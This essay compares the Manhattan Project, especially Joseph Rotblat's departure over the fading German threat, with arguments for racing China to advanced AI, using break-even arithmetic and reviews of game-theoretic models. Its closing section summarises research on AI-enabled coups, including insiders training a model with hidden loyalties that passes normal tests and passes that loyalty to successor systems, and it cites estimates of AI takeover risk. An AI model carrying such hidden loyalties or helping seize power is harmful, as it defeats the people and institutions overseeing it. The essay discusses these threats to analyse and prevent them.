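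People on the project also had some evidence that Germany was unlikely to build a bomb first. Building one had taken enormous factories, a large part of American industry and several years, in a country that nobody was bombing. Rotblat said in 1998 that he saw this as soon as he reached the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in early 1944. He could not believe that Germany would do the same sooner while losing a war, though he still worried that its physicists might find a shortcut.

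### From Germany to Japan

The project's leaders had meanwhile begun to consider Japanese targets. On 5 May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, the small group that oversaw the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. According to the minutes, most members seemed to favour the Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific, and one general suggested Tokyo. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. So the committee preferred Japan partly because it still took the German programme seriously.

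Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, calls this discussion a "blue-sky exercise", since the bomb barely existed and nobody knew how the war would go. But later decisions also suggest that the target was Japan. In the second half of 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The air force never intended to use the B-29 in Europe, although the British Lancaster could have carried the bomb there. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan, and the surviving summary of their agreement does not mention Germany. Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." Makhijani found no plans for using the bomb against Germany.

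On the other side, Groves says in Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* that Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" in December 1944 to order an atomic attack on Germany if the fighting in Europe reached a stalemate. That story depends on Groves's word, and even if true it doesn't support Rotblat's version of the argument, because Roosevelt would have been using the bomb rather than deterring anyone with it. The historical essay *Four Days in May* finds no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use the bomb, though they discussed how, where and when to use it.

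Most of the scientists did not know this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Makhijani in 1995 that the 1943 minutes amazed him, because he had believed until the German surrender that Germany was the first target. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, had thought the same in 1944. Groves allowed people to know only what their own jobs required, and he used the fear of a German bomb to drive them on. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, saw that the choice of target mattered, and told the president in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

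### Why Rotblat left

Rotblat told his story in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Nuclear Museum reprints a long extract as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944, Rotblat was living with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos when Groves came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day to hold down the German army, and he had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory.

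Rotblat's doubts grew over the following months. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr sometimes talked to him about the nuclear arms race that Bohr expected between East and West. The war in Europe looked likely to end before the bomb was ready. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to return to Britain.

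Chadwick came back with the news that the head of security had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission and for reasons he says had nothing to do with the project. The agents had also invented conversations, complete with dates, which he could disprove. The security chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. In the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Atom Bomb, Einstein and Me*, he says he heard no more of the project until the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

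The reason Rotblat heard most often from scientists who stayed on the project was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, and meant to join the debate about the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

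Saving American lives is a separate lesser-evil argument because the greater evil is different, so anyone who stayed for that reason needed to defend it separately. Walzer rejected it. Curiosity and ambition explain why people stayed but don't justify it. Rotblat did not exempt himself, and ended by saying he couldn't guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### How far to trust the story

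Rotblat's memory is the only source for Groves's remark at dinner. Chadwick left no known account of it, and Rotblat thought he might have mentioned it to one colleague at most. The wording also varies. Rotblat's essay calls subduing the Russians "the real purpose" and adds "whatever his exact words". The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* has "the whole purpose". Rotblat described it to Sherwin as one purpose among others. The difference matters because a general might naturally see a postwar use for the bomb, but if subduing the Russians was the whole purpose, the German threat was a pretext.

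Some of the surrounding facts fit Rotblat's account. Groves testified under oath in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he regarded Russia as the enemy and ran the project on that basis, although by 1954 he had every reason to say so. In a comment on *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that he had checked Groves's travels and found that he was at Los Alamos twice that March. Norris also noted that Rotblat took another eight months to leave. The remark may have shocked Rotblat, but the news about Germany better explains why he left.

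Rotblat was sure that Chadwick gave him this news in October 1944, which surprised Sherwin because it was before the Alsos findings. The Department of Energy says November. October is quite possible, because British intelligence had reached its conclusion the year before and Chadwick headed the British mission.

Rotblat may also have had other reasons to leave, and other people had reasons to want him gone. He wrote that he had left out personal elements, though he did not consider them unimportant. He had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and his wife Tola was trapped in occupied Poland, where the Nazis murdered her. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues he was partly pushed out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home with what they knew, so it suited Chadwick to have fewer foreigners in his team. But that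 quarrel came to a head in December, so if Rotblat asked to leave in October or November, it may have made his release easier without prompting his request. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's essay suggests, "but no less noble".

One detail of Rotblat's account looks wrong. He said that a box containing all his documents disappeared on the train to New York, and some people suspect the security chief of taking it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. But the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of his papers from Los Alamos. This is a reason to be careful with his other details, though the outline of the story does not depend on the box.

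### Was he the only one?

Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the American-British bomb project on moral grounds. The Department of Energy makes the safer claim that he was the only one to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. The minutes that discuss Truk mention that Edward Condon, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, had resigned by May 1943, but historians usually attribute his departure to the secrecy rules.

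Neither claim is easy to prove. Rotblat had to give a false reason for leaving and did not publish the true one until 1985. Historians have not found anyone else who did the same, but if another scientist left on the same terms and never wrote about it, the records would probably list a family problem or a better job as the reason.

Other physicists refused to join at all. Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of fission, said, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* lists her and the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti among those who refused, and Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* adds Max Born. Isidor Rabi turned down the post of deputy director and came only as a consultant. Meitner went further than Rotblat, because she refused while a German bomb still looked possible. Rotblat had accepted the lesser-evil argument and left because one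 of its factual premises had turned out to be false.

### The scientists who stayed

Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked, called a meeting at Los Alamos in the last winter of the war to discuss what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, tried to talk him out of holding it, but then attended and argued that they should finish the bomb. He said the nations were about to found the United Nations and needed to know that such a weapon existed, or they would plan the peace without knowing about it. The argument was serious and persuaded Wilson, but it had nothing to do with Germany. In a documentary many years later, Wilson said he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany fell. *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* contrasts him with Rotblat as a man who had qualms but kept working on the bomb to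 the end.

Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined the project because of the danger from Germany, and that his moral failure was to forget this reason. When Germany was beaten, it never occurred to him to reconsider why he was still working on the bomb. Arendt's complaint about people who choose the lesser evil fits him. He seems to have been typical, since according to the CERN Courier few people at the laboratory questioned whether to carry on, although Germany's defeat was imminent and everyone knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

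The scientists in Chicago had finished most of their work and were more rebellious. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck warned, in what is now called the Franck Report, that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place and putting atomic energy under international control. A government advisory body, the Interim Committee, had already discussed a demonstration over lunch and rejected it. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the advisers feared that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might move prisoners of war into the area, and that the weapon would lose its power to shock.

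Szilard, who had helped to start the project, drafted a petition to President Truman on 17 July, the day after the first test. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) wrote that "until recently" the scientists had had to fear an atomic attack on America. Germany's defeat had ended that danger, so the 68 Chicago signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been offered clear terms and refused them. The petition never reached him. The army did forward a warning from Oswald Brewster, an engineer for one of the project's contractors. According to Raw Story's *The untold story of the only A-bomb whistleblower OC Brewster*, he had supported the race with Germany, but two weeks after the German surrender he sent the 3,000-word warning to Truman, Stimson and the future Secretary of State, James Byrnes.

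These protests came very late. The Chicago scientists were arguing about the use of a bomb they had already helped build, and the officials who would decide had been discussing Japanese targets for two years. By then, those officials could not plausibly claim to be in a race. On 25 April 1945, Stimson told Truman that no other country could reach America's position for some years (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

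Makhijani thinks that the project's size helped to keep it going. At times it used more of the highest-priority ratings for scarce materials than all other American programmes combined. In March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. A War Department official said that Congress wouldn't investigate the project if it succeeded, and would investigate nothing else if it failed. Officials who had spent that much on a weapon had a strong motive to show that it had been worth having, whatever Germany was doing.

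### How well the comparison with AI holds

The Manhattan Project shows how an honest person can overestimate a rival. Compton knew little about Germany's work, so he imagined the Germans doing what he would have done. Aschenbrenner's forecast that China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms relies on similar reasoning, inferring what China will do from what it could do. American officials made a related mistake about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. These cases don't show that anyone is overestimating China, but they do show why an estimate from someone who wants a bigger programme needs independent checking.

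The parallel with AI is weaker on secrecy so far. Groves could keep the news about Germany from the people it most concerned, and Rotblat could not tell his friends why he was leaving, whereas Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic to interviewers. But the government crash programme that the congressional commission wanted would probably have secrecy rules like Groves's, and researchers inside it might learn very late that the reason for their work no longer applied.

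The momentum behind the Manhattan Project has a closer parallel in AI development. AI companies have also committed vast sums, and many people's careers and savings depend on the work continuing. Carlsmith admitted that his shares in Anthropic give him a financial stake in this.

The two cases are very different in other ways. The physicists of 1939 faced a government that was already conquering Europe, and they could not negotiate with it. The United States and China are at peace, trade with each other and have begun to discuss a hotline for AI incidents. Delay is therefore less dangerous now than in 1942.

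An atomic bomb also does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Apart from an early worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations dispelled, the danger lay mainly in what governments would do with the bomb, so Rotblat could hope to build one that would never be used. AI developers can't separate building from use in the same way, because an AI system is useful only when it is running, and the feared loss of control could happen during development, before anyone has decided to use the system against a rival.

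One government ran the Manhattan Project and could have ended it with an order. Several private companies are building advanced AI, and even if China gave up, each would still be competing with the others, and its customers and investors would still expect it to continue.

An AI company might even have a good reason to continue after learning that its rival had given up, as Rotblat learned that Germany had. The wartime bomb had no civilian use, so there was little reason to build it without an enemy, but AI could bring medicines and wealth as well as military power. An AI researcher could therefore honestly say that beating China had never been the only goal. But then the benefits alone would have to justify the danger. Amodei may believe they do if people build AI carefully enough. Carlsmith does not, so the news would give him a reason to reconsider, at least if the other companies were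 also willing to slow down.

### Whether the fear was reasonable

A defender of the Manhattan Project can reply that this criticism relies on hindsight. German scientists had discovered fission, Germany still had Heisenberg, and it had started a war. Nobody in London or Washington could have known that German officials would decide against building a bomb. The Allies had to act on the evidence they had, and their fear of a German bomb could be reasonable even though it turned out to be mistaken.

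This reply is convincing for 1939 to 1942. Wellerstein, who is no apologist for Groves, also thinks the fears of those years were arguably justified, since the two countries were in similar positions. The case for racing to build AI is strong if it is as good as the case for starting atomic research in 1939.

What happened afterwards is harder to defend. A defender could say that Groves was right to hold out for proof that Germany had no bomb, because even a small chance of an atomic attack on London was worth guarding against. That would be a good argument if the Allies had meant to keep their bomb in reserve, as Rotblat did, because the precaution would then have cost mostly money. But the officials in charge never accepted that restriction. Even by Groves's standard, the precaution was no longer needed once Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, almost ten weeks before the first test.

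Racing to guard against a rival's AI is riskier than building the bomb to guard against Germany's, because each month of racing may add to the danger for everyone. Anyone unsure what China is doing should therefore try hard to find out, rather than assume that it is safe to keep racing in the meantime. The Allies sent scientists into Europe behind the advancing troops to find out whether there was a German bomb, and the scientists correctly concluded that there was not. Makhijani found that their conclusion made no difference to the Manhattan Project.

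## Comparing the two dangers in numbers

General Groves kept building the atomic bomb because Germany might have had one too, and nobody made him say how small that chance would have to be before he stopped. People who want to race to advanced AI should give a more exact answer, because the race itself could cause a catastrophe. Simple arithmetic can show how much extra danger they could justify, given their beliefs about premises 2, 4 and 5.

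### The break-even condition

One way to compare the two dangers is to score a catastrophe, such as human extinction after a loss of control, as 0, a future led by democracies as 1, and a future led by the rival as *a*. The value of *a* depends on the highest chance of catastrophe someone would accept to swap a guaranteed rival-led future for a gamble between a democratic future and catastrophe. Someone who would accept at most a 50% chance has *a* = 0.5, and someone who would accept at most 10% has *a* = 0.9.

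Let *x* be the chance of catastrophe if democracies race and *y* the chance if they hold back. Let *w* and *u* be the chances that democracies still lead in each case, provided there is no catastrophe. On average, racing turns out better when

(1 − *x*)(*a* + *w*(1 − *a*)) is greater than (1 − *y*)(*a* + *u*(1 − *a*)).

The first bracket on each side is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the average value of the future that follows, which is *a* if the rival leads and 1 if democracies do.

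Suppose that racing gives democracies a 90% chance of leading, while holding back gives them a 50% chance and carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If an authoritarian lead is worth half as much as a democratic one (*a* = 0.5), holding back scores 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675, and racing scores 0.95 × (1 − *x*). Racing is then better only if *x*, its risk of catastrophe, is below about 29%. The table changes one number at a time. All of these figures are illustrative and not estimates.

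| Change to the example | Racing is better only if *x* is below about |
|---|---|
| No change | 29% |
| The rival-led future is nearly as good (*a* = 0.9) | 14% |
| Holding back costs little of the lead (*u* = 0.8) | 15% |
| Holding back is more dangerous (*y* = 0.3) | 45% |
| The rival-led future is as bad as catastrophe (*a* = 0) | 50% |
| The rival-led future is worse than extinction (*a* = −0.5) | 74% |

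Someone with *a* = 0.9 would still much prefer the democracies to win, but thinks a rival's victory is far better than extinction, so racing is worthwhile to them only if it adds less than about four percentage points to the risk of extinction. The limit is almost as low for someone who fears the rival as much as before but thinks the democracies would probably keep their lead without racing. The size of the lead over China can therefore matter as much as how bad China's government is.

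A more dangerous alternative helps the case for racing less than the table suggests. The limit rises from 29% to 45%, but the danger that racing can add within that limit falls from 19 percentage points to 15. A rival's carelessness supports racing much more strongly if a democratic win would stop the rival from building its own system, because racing could then make a catastrophe less likely overall.

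With *a* = −0.5, racing is worthwhile even if it is much more likely than not to end in extinction. If *a* is −1, any risk short of certainty is acceptable, and below −1 even certain extinction scores better than holding back. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead would be literally true only if *a* were around −1 or below. Presumably few people who say such things mean to endorse a value that low.

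### niplav's simulation

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, worked through a similar comparison by computer. The method was a Monte Carlo analysis, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity many thousands of times and averages the results.

In this analysis, niplav scored extinction at 0 and a cautious international project that built the technology first at 1. On average, an American victory in a race scored 0.95, while a Chinese victory scored 0.8 after a race and 0.85 if the United States had not raced. The Chinese scores were high partly because niplav thought extinction far worse than life under the Chinese government. The analysis put the chance of extinction at 10% if the United States won a race, 20% if China won it, and 15% if China built the technology without an American competitor.

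Racing scored 0.754 and not racing 0.722, although niplav had expected not racing to score higher. The averages imply that the United States won only about 53% of the simulated races, so the overall chance of extinction was just under 15% with a race, compared with 15% without one. Since racing added no danger, a mild preference for an American-led future was enough to favour it. If the risk from an American victory had been about 16% instead of 10%, the result would have reversed. In a footnote, niplav estimates that risk at about 55%, though someone who believed this would presumably raise the other risks too.

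One reader objected that niplav had assumed the conclusion. When setting the risks, niplav reasoned that AI safety depends mostly on how hard the problem is and not much on human effort, whereas people fear races precisely because they reduce that effort. niplav answered that effort did matter in the model, since the international project had only a 2% chance of causing extinction. The objection still applies to the comparison between racing and not racing, where the two overall risks were nearly equal.

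Another reader noticed that the program drew the American and Chinese dates independently, although a breakthrough that helped one country would probably help the other. This is why the United States won barely half the races despite a one-year lead. niplav linked the dates and reported no perceptible change in the results. That is odd, because the correction should have made the United States win more often and so strengthened the case for racing. If it had won five races in six, racing would have scored about 0.82 with the post's other numbers unchanged.

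niplav also asked when the United States should give up racing and try to persuade China to join an international project. The post's answer was that this is worthwhile if it has at least a 20% chance of success. But niplav tried only two values, 10%, which scored 0.748, and 20%, which scored 0.774. The break-even point lies between them, at about 12 or 13%.

Even that figure depends on the United States continuing to hold back if China refused. A supporter of an international project objected in the comments that governments can advocate such a project while racing until the rival agrees. If a government could still race after talks failed, the talks would be worthwhile even with a much smaller chance of success, as long as they took little time.

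### Higher estimates of the danger

Some forecasters think the danger is much greater than niplav estimates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. As an illustration, the group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if American companies go at full speed. It thinks government limits on each company's risk could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China.

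If these figures were right, racing at full speed would be very hard to defend. With *a* = 0.5 and a 90% chance of winning, racing would score 0.24. Slowing down would score 0.30 even if it were certain to give China the lead. A proponent of racing would have to dispute the 75% or put a much lower value on a Chinese-led future.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan built a fuller model around the same example, with the rival starting six months behind. Gan calculated an 80% chance of a global catastrophe if both countries race at full speed, and 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months. If both pause, the chance is 27% with a twelve-month pause and 7% with a twenty-four-month pause. In this model the leader can pause for twelve months without being overtaken, so *u* would stay close to *w*. This is because the rival makes most of its progress by picking up the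 leader's discoveries, and it has fewer left to pick up as it closes the gap.

These results depend heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the other country carries on until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a twenty-four-month joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

Gan's model also shows why changing one number at a time can mislead. A ceiling on monthly risk reduces the danger posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global danger from 80% to 97% if the rival keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most when AI is at its most dangerous, so the rival catches up during that period and adds its own danger.

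Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites two sources for 75%, a forecasting group's estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These figures describe different events under different conditions, so averaging them would make no sense. In Gan's model, using 25% instead of 75% gives a race between the two countries a 28% risk. If *y* stays at 10%, that is just under the 29% limit in the worked example, while 80% is far above it.

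Evidence about catastrophe would not determine *a*. To find out when countries would agree to pause, Gan assigned a value of 1 to a country's survival and another 4 to its control of the future, which makes *a* equal to 0.2. Gan says no evidence guides the choice of these values.

### Options other than racing and holding back

The break-even condition assumes the rival's behaviour is fixed, but a rival may slow down if others do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both countries as choosing whether to race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, though a country that pauses can still win.

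Suppose two countries in the paper's model are equally capable, fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and convinced that the loser gets nothing. By the paper's formulas, if one country pauses, the other does best to pause too when *a*, converted to the scale used here, is above about 0.61. If one races, the other should pause only when *a* is above about 0.90. Between those values, each country does best to match the other's choice. Someone who places a rival-led future at 0.75 therefore has to consider whether the rival would agree to pause before judging whether racing is justified. The model leaves out a good deal, since it assumes that each country decides only once and that pausing is perfectly safe.

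Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, found a similar pattern in a model of two competing firms, which they say may also apply to states. When the danger is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, and both know that the other is rational, they stop before the danger passes a definite limit. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. A government could therefore reduce the danger by improving monitoring and trust, options that a choice between racing and holding back leaves out. In their model, however, better monitoring can make matters worse for a time when trust is moderate, because each firm waits to see the other stop first.

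*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that there is a "suicide region" in which countries race although the expected outcome is negative. In its model, a country that comes second has no chance of controlling the technology, so even a small chance of controlling it safely is a reason to go first. This may explain why governments race, but it does not justify racing. A lesser-evil justification requires racing to produce a better result than not racing, and two governments can each have a reason to race even when doing so makes everyone worse off.

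A more favourable view of a rival's victory can also make racing more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, but describes this as unrealistic because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Correcting the assumption would make breaking an agreement more tempting, since losing the resulting race would be less terrible. In the table above, a higher *a* counts against racing because the alternative is holding back, which risks defeat. Under a working agreement neither side is defeated, so the risk of defeat comes from racing. Whether the claim that a Chinese victory would not be so bad支持 counts for or against racing therefore depends on what the alternative to racing is.

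*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that wanting to stop a rival from becoming dominant is as good a reason for cooperation, or for carefully designed deterrence, as it is for racing, and that both alternatives are viable and much less dangerous. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a cooperative plan in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan goes ahead. He and his co-authors gave Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

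The forecast includes the chance that no president tries to negotiate a deal, so a figure below niplav's 20% threshold doesn't show that negotiation is a poor bet. Replacing niplav's 2% risk for an international project with Kokotajlo's 15% would raise the necessary chance of success to about 25%. But Kokotajlo also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so he would score racing far lower than niplav did. Combining his risk for an agreement with niplav's risk for racing would therefore bias the comparison against negotiation.

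### Imposing the risk and choosing the numbers

A result slightly in favour of racing would not meet McMahan's condition that the harm prevented be substantially greater than the harm done. He sets no ratio, but if the benefit of securing the lead had to be at least twice the harm from the added danger, the limit in the worked example would fall from 29% to about 19%.

People also disagree about *a*, and using a single average obscures whose view prevails. An American with *a* = 0.5 could accept a 20% risk in the worked example. A Peruvian who expects to live under foreign influence whoever wins the race might have *a* = 0.9, and could accept no more than about 14%. Governments usually set far lower limits on the risk anyone may impose on the public. The AI Futures Project would allow each company a risk of roughly 1% a month, which it acknowledges is enormous by the standards of aviation.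 American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The people who choose the numbers often have an interest in the result. A company that wants to race can choose a low *x*, and a government that wants to dominate the future can choose a low *a*. Opponents can choose high values. niplav's surprise is some evidence of good faith, though one person guessed nearly all the inputs. A reader called the exercise false precision and suggested ranking the possible futures instead. niplav replied, fairly, that a ranking leaves out how likely each future is, and a choice between risks depends on that.

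Writing down *a*, *u* and *y* before working out the largest acceptable *x* would make it harder to choose the numbers to fit the answer. It would also commit whoever wrote them down to changing course if the danger turned out to be higher than that. In June, Bessent ranked a Chinese lead as a greater worry than safety but gave no figures, so nobody can tell how dangerous AI would have to become before he put safety first.

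## Authoritarian and democratic control of advanced AI compared

Anyone who considers a Chinese lead worse than the dangers of AI itself must believe that the Chinese government would use the technology very badly and that an American government would use it much better. Proponents of racing usually argue for the first belief and assume the second. The first is fairly easy to defend, at least as a forecast of what AI would make possible, but the second is harder because the AI capabilities that could keep a dictator in power could also let an elected leader ignore the people who restrain him.

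### Surveillance and obedience

Dictatorships have always needed many helpers. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway. The security forces did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Amodei thinks this need for helpers limits repression today, because people often refuse to be as cruel as they are ordered to be. His January 2026 essay describes how AI could remove that limit. Software that could break into almost any computer and understand everything on it could list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never openly said so. Drones could follow every citizen. A chatbot with years of information about someone could persuade them of almost any opinion. The robotic police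 Aschenbrenner describes would never disobey, so they would have fired on the crowd in Leipzig if ordered to.

Some evidence on surveillance comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied police use of facial recognition in China. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts and 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition systems. When unrest rose in a prefecture (the level of government below a province), the police there bought more facial recognition over the next three months. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations.

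It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, since some combinations of rain, thunder and visibility make unrest more likely and the police do not control them. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had also accumulated more cameras, the effect fell by half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the result came from the police systems and not simply from better-run local governments.

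Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This modestly but directly supports Amodei's claim that AI lets a government control people with fewer helpers. The AI industry benefited too. Companies that won police contracts after a period of unrest released about 49% more software over the next two years, some of it for commercial customers.

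Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. They measured ordinary local unrest, and their simplest estimate for AI without cameras is only borderline significant. Facial recognition is also far from advanced AI. They did not compare China with a democracy, where police might use the same systems in much the same way. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Palantir, one of the companies through which Anthropic supplies Claude to classified American networks, also sells software that US immigration officers use to track down migrants. In the United States, unlike in China, newspapers can report this and courts can stop it.

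### Rule that outlives the ruler

One version of the argument is that a dictatorship with advanced AI might never end. This would be a case of lock-in, in which later generations cannot change the political order. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls a totalitarian regime "stable" if it could last indefinitely.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known treatment of the subject, the chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In his summary of it, *What the Future Holds*, he says the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime's lifespan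 depends mostly on succession. So he worried about technology that would solve the succession problem, and about any move towards world government, which would have no foreign enemies to defeat it.

Caplan wrote before anyone had built AI that could plausibly run a ministry. A dictator with advanced AI could leave behind systems that kept enforcing his wishes after he died, and if he had also beaten every rival, no outside army could remove them. Nobody knows whether AI systems could follow one person's instructions for centuries as the world changed, but it is at least easier to imagine than a human bureaucracy doing so.

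On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He said the chance would fall to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and rise to 25% if it shrank to one. He admitted that these figures were guesses, but the spread between them shows that he feared a single world government whoever set it up. A democratic coalition that dominated every other state would prevent a Chinese world dictatorship, but it would also create the condition Caplan thought most dangerous.

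80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously and lists AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons among the things that could make such a regime stable. It thinks this outcome is less likely than some other global catastrophes, but is very unsure about that.

China's own history gives some reason to doubt that an authoritarian victory would be permanent. Deng's government was a dictatorship that sent the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but it was far less murderous than Mao's. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would mean endless tyranny has to assume that AI would prevent a similar change. That assumption may be right, but so far it rests on reasoning about how AI could prevent such a change, with no example to test it on.

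### Power over other countries

A large enough lead in AI could also let one country coerce the rest. Amodei writes that if only one state's military had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. He is not sure nuclear weapons would still protect other countries, since AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover might even proceed through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no obvious moment to threaten a nuclear response.

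This danger doesn't depend on the winner's form of government. An elected government with the same lead could also coerce other states, and Amodei wants some of this coercion because he hopes a democratic coalition would contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. To show that an authoritarian lead would be worse for foreigners, a proponent also needs a claim about how each government would choose to use its lead.

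Amodei also describes a future like that of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have advanced AI, none can conquer the others, and each represses its own people. An American lead would do little to protect people in China from their government, because AI a year or two behind the best would still be good enough to watch 1.4 billion people. The lead would protect them only if the United States used it to interfere inside China, which is a far more aggressive plan than being first. Part of the harm people fear from authoritarian AI would therefore happen whoever won the race.

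### How AI could enable a coup in a democracy

Laws restrain elected leaders, and so do the people who have to carry out their orders. A president who lost an election and wanted to stay in office would need officers to deploy troops, soldiers to obey the officers, and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refused, the attempt would fail. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

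The paper's argument begins with the observation that even dictators depend on other people's work. Once AI can fight, administer and produce as well as people can, a leader no longer needs their consent. Power then depends on whom the AI obeys, and the paper describes several ways it could end up obeying very few people.

Institutions could openly give a head of state an army that would obey unlawful orders. For example, a head of state might order autonomous weapons for the army, and the designers might build them to follow the chain of command, with the head of state at the top. Human soldiers swear an oath to the constitution and can refuse an unlawful order. Unless somebody insists on an equivalent for machines, each step towards automating the army reduces the number of people who could stop an illegal order, even if nobody involved is planning a coup.

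A coup could also be prepared in secret. People inside an AI company, or spies who had broken into it, could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in every test. The government and the army might then adopt it for ordinary reasons. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the model could pass its hidden loyalty on to later versions. The plotters wouldn't need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the remaining forces stayed out.

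The remaining risk in the paper is exclusive access to advanced AI. If AI begins to speed up AI research, one project could pull far ahead of the others within months. The few people in charge of it could have huge numbers of AI copies work on strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, possibly without their colleagues' knowledge. They could use these abilities to win over or disable an existing army, or to build their own armed force using new factories. An elected leader could use them more gradually, to discredit opponents and weaken the courts until no check on the leader's power remained.

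Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think governments and companies could prevent much of this if they act early. They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. They also want armies to buy from more than one supplier, and several separate bodies to have access to the most powerful systems so that no office can use them alone.

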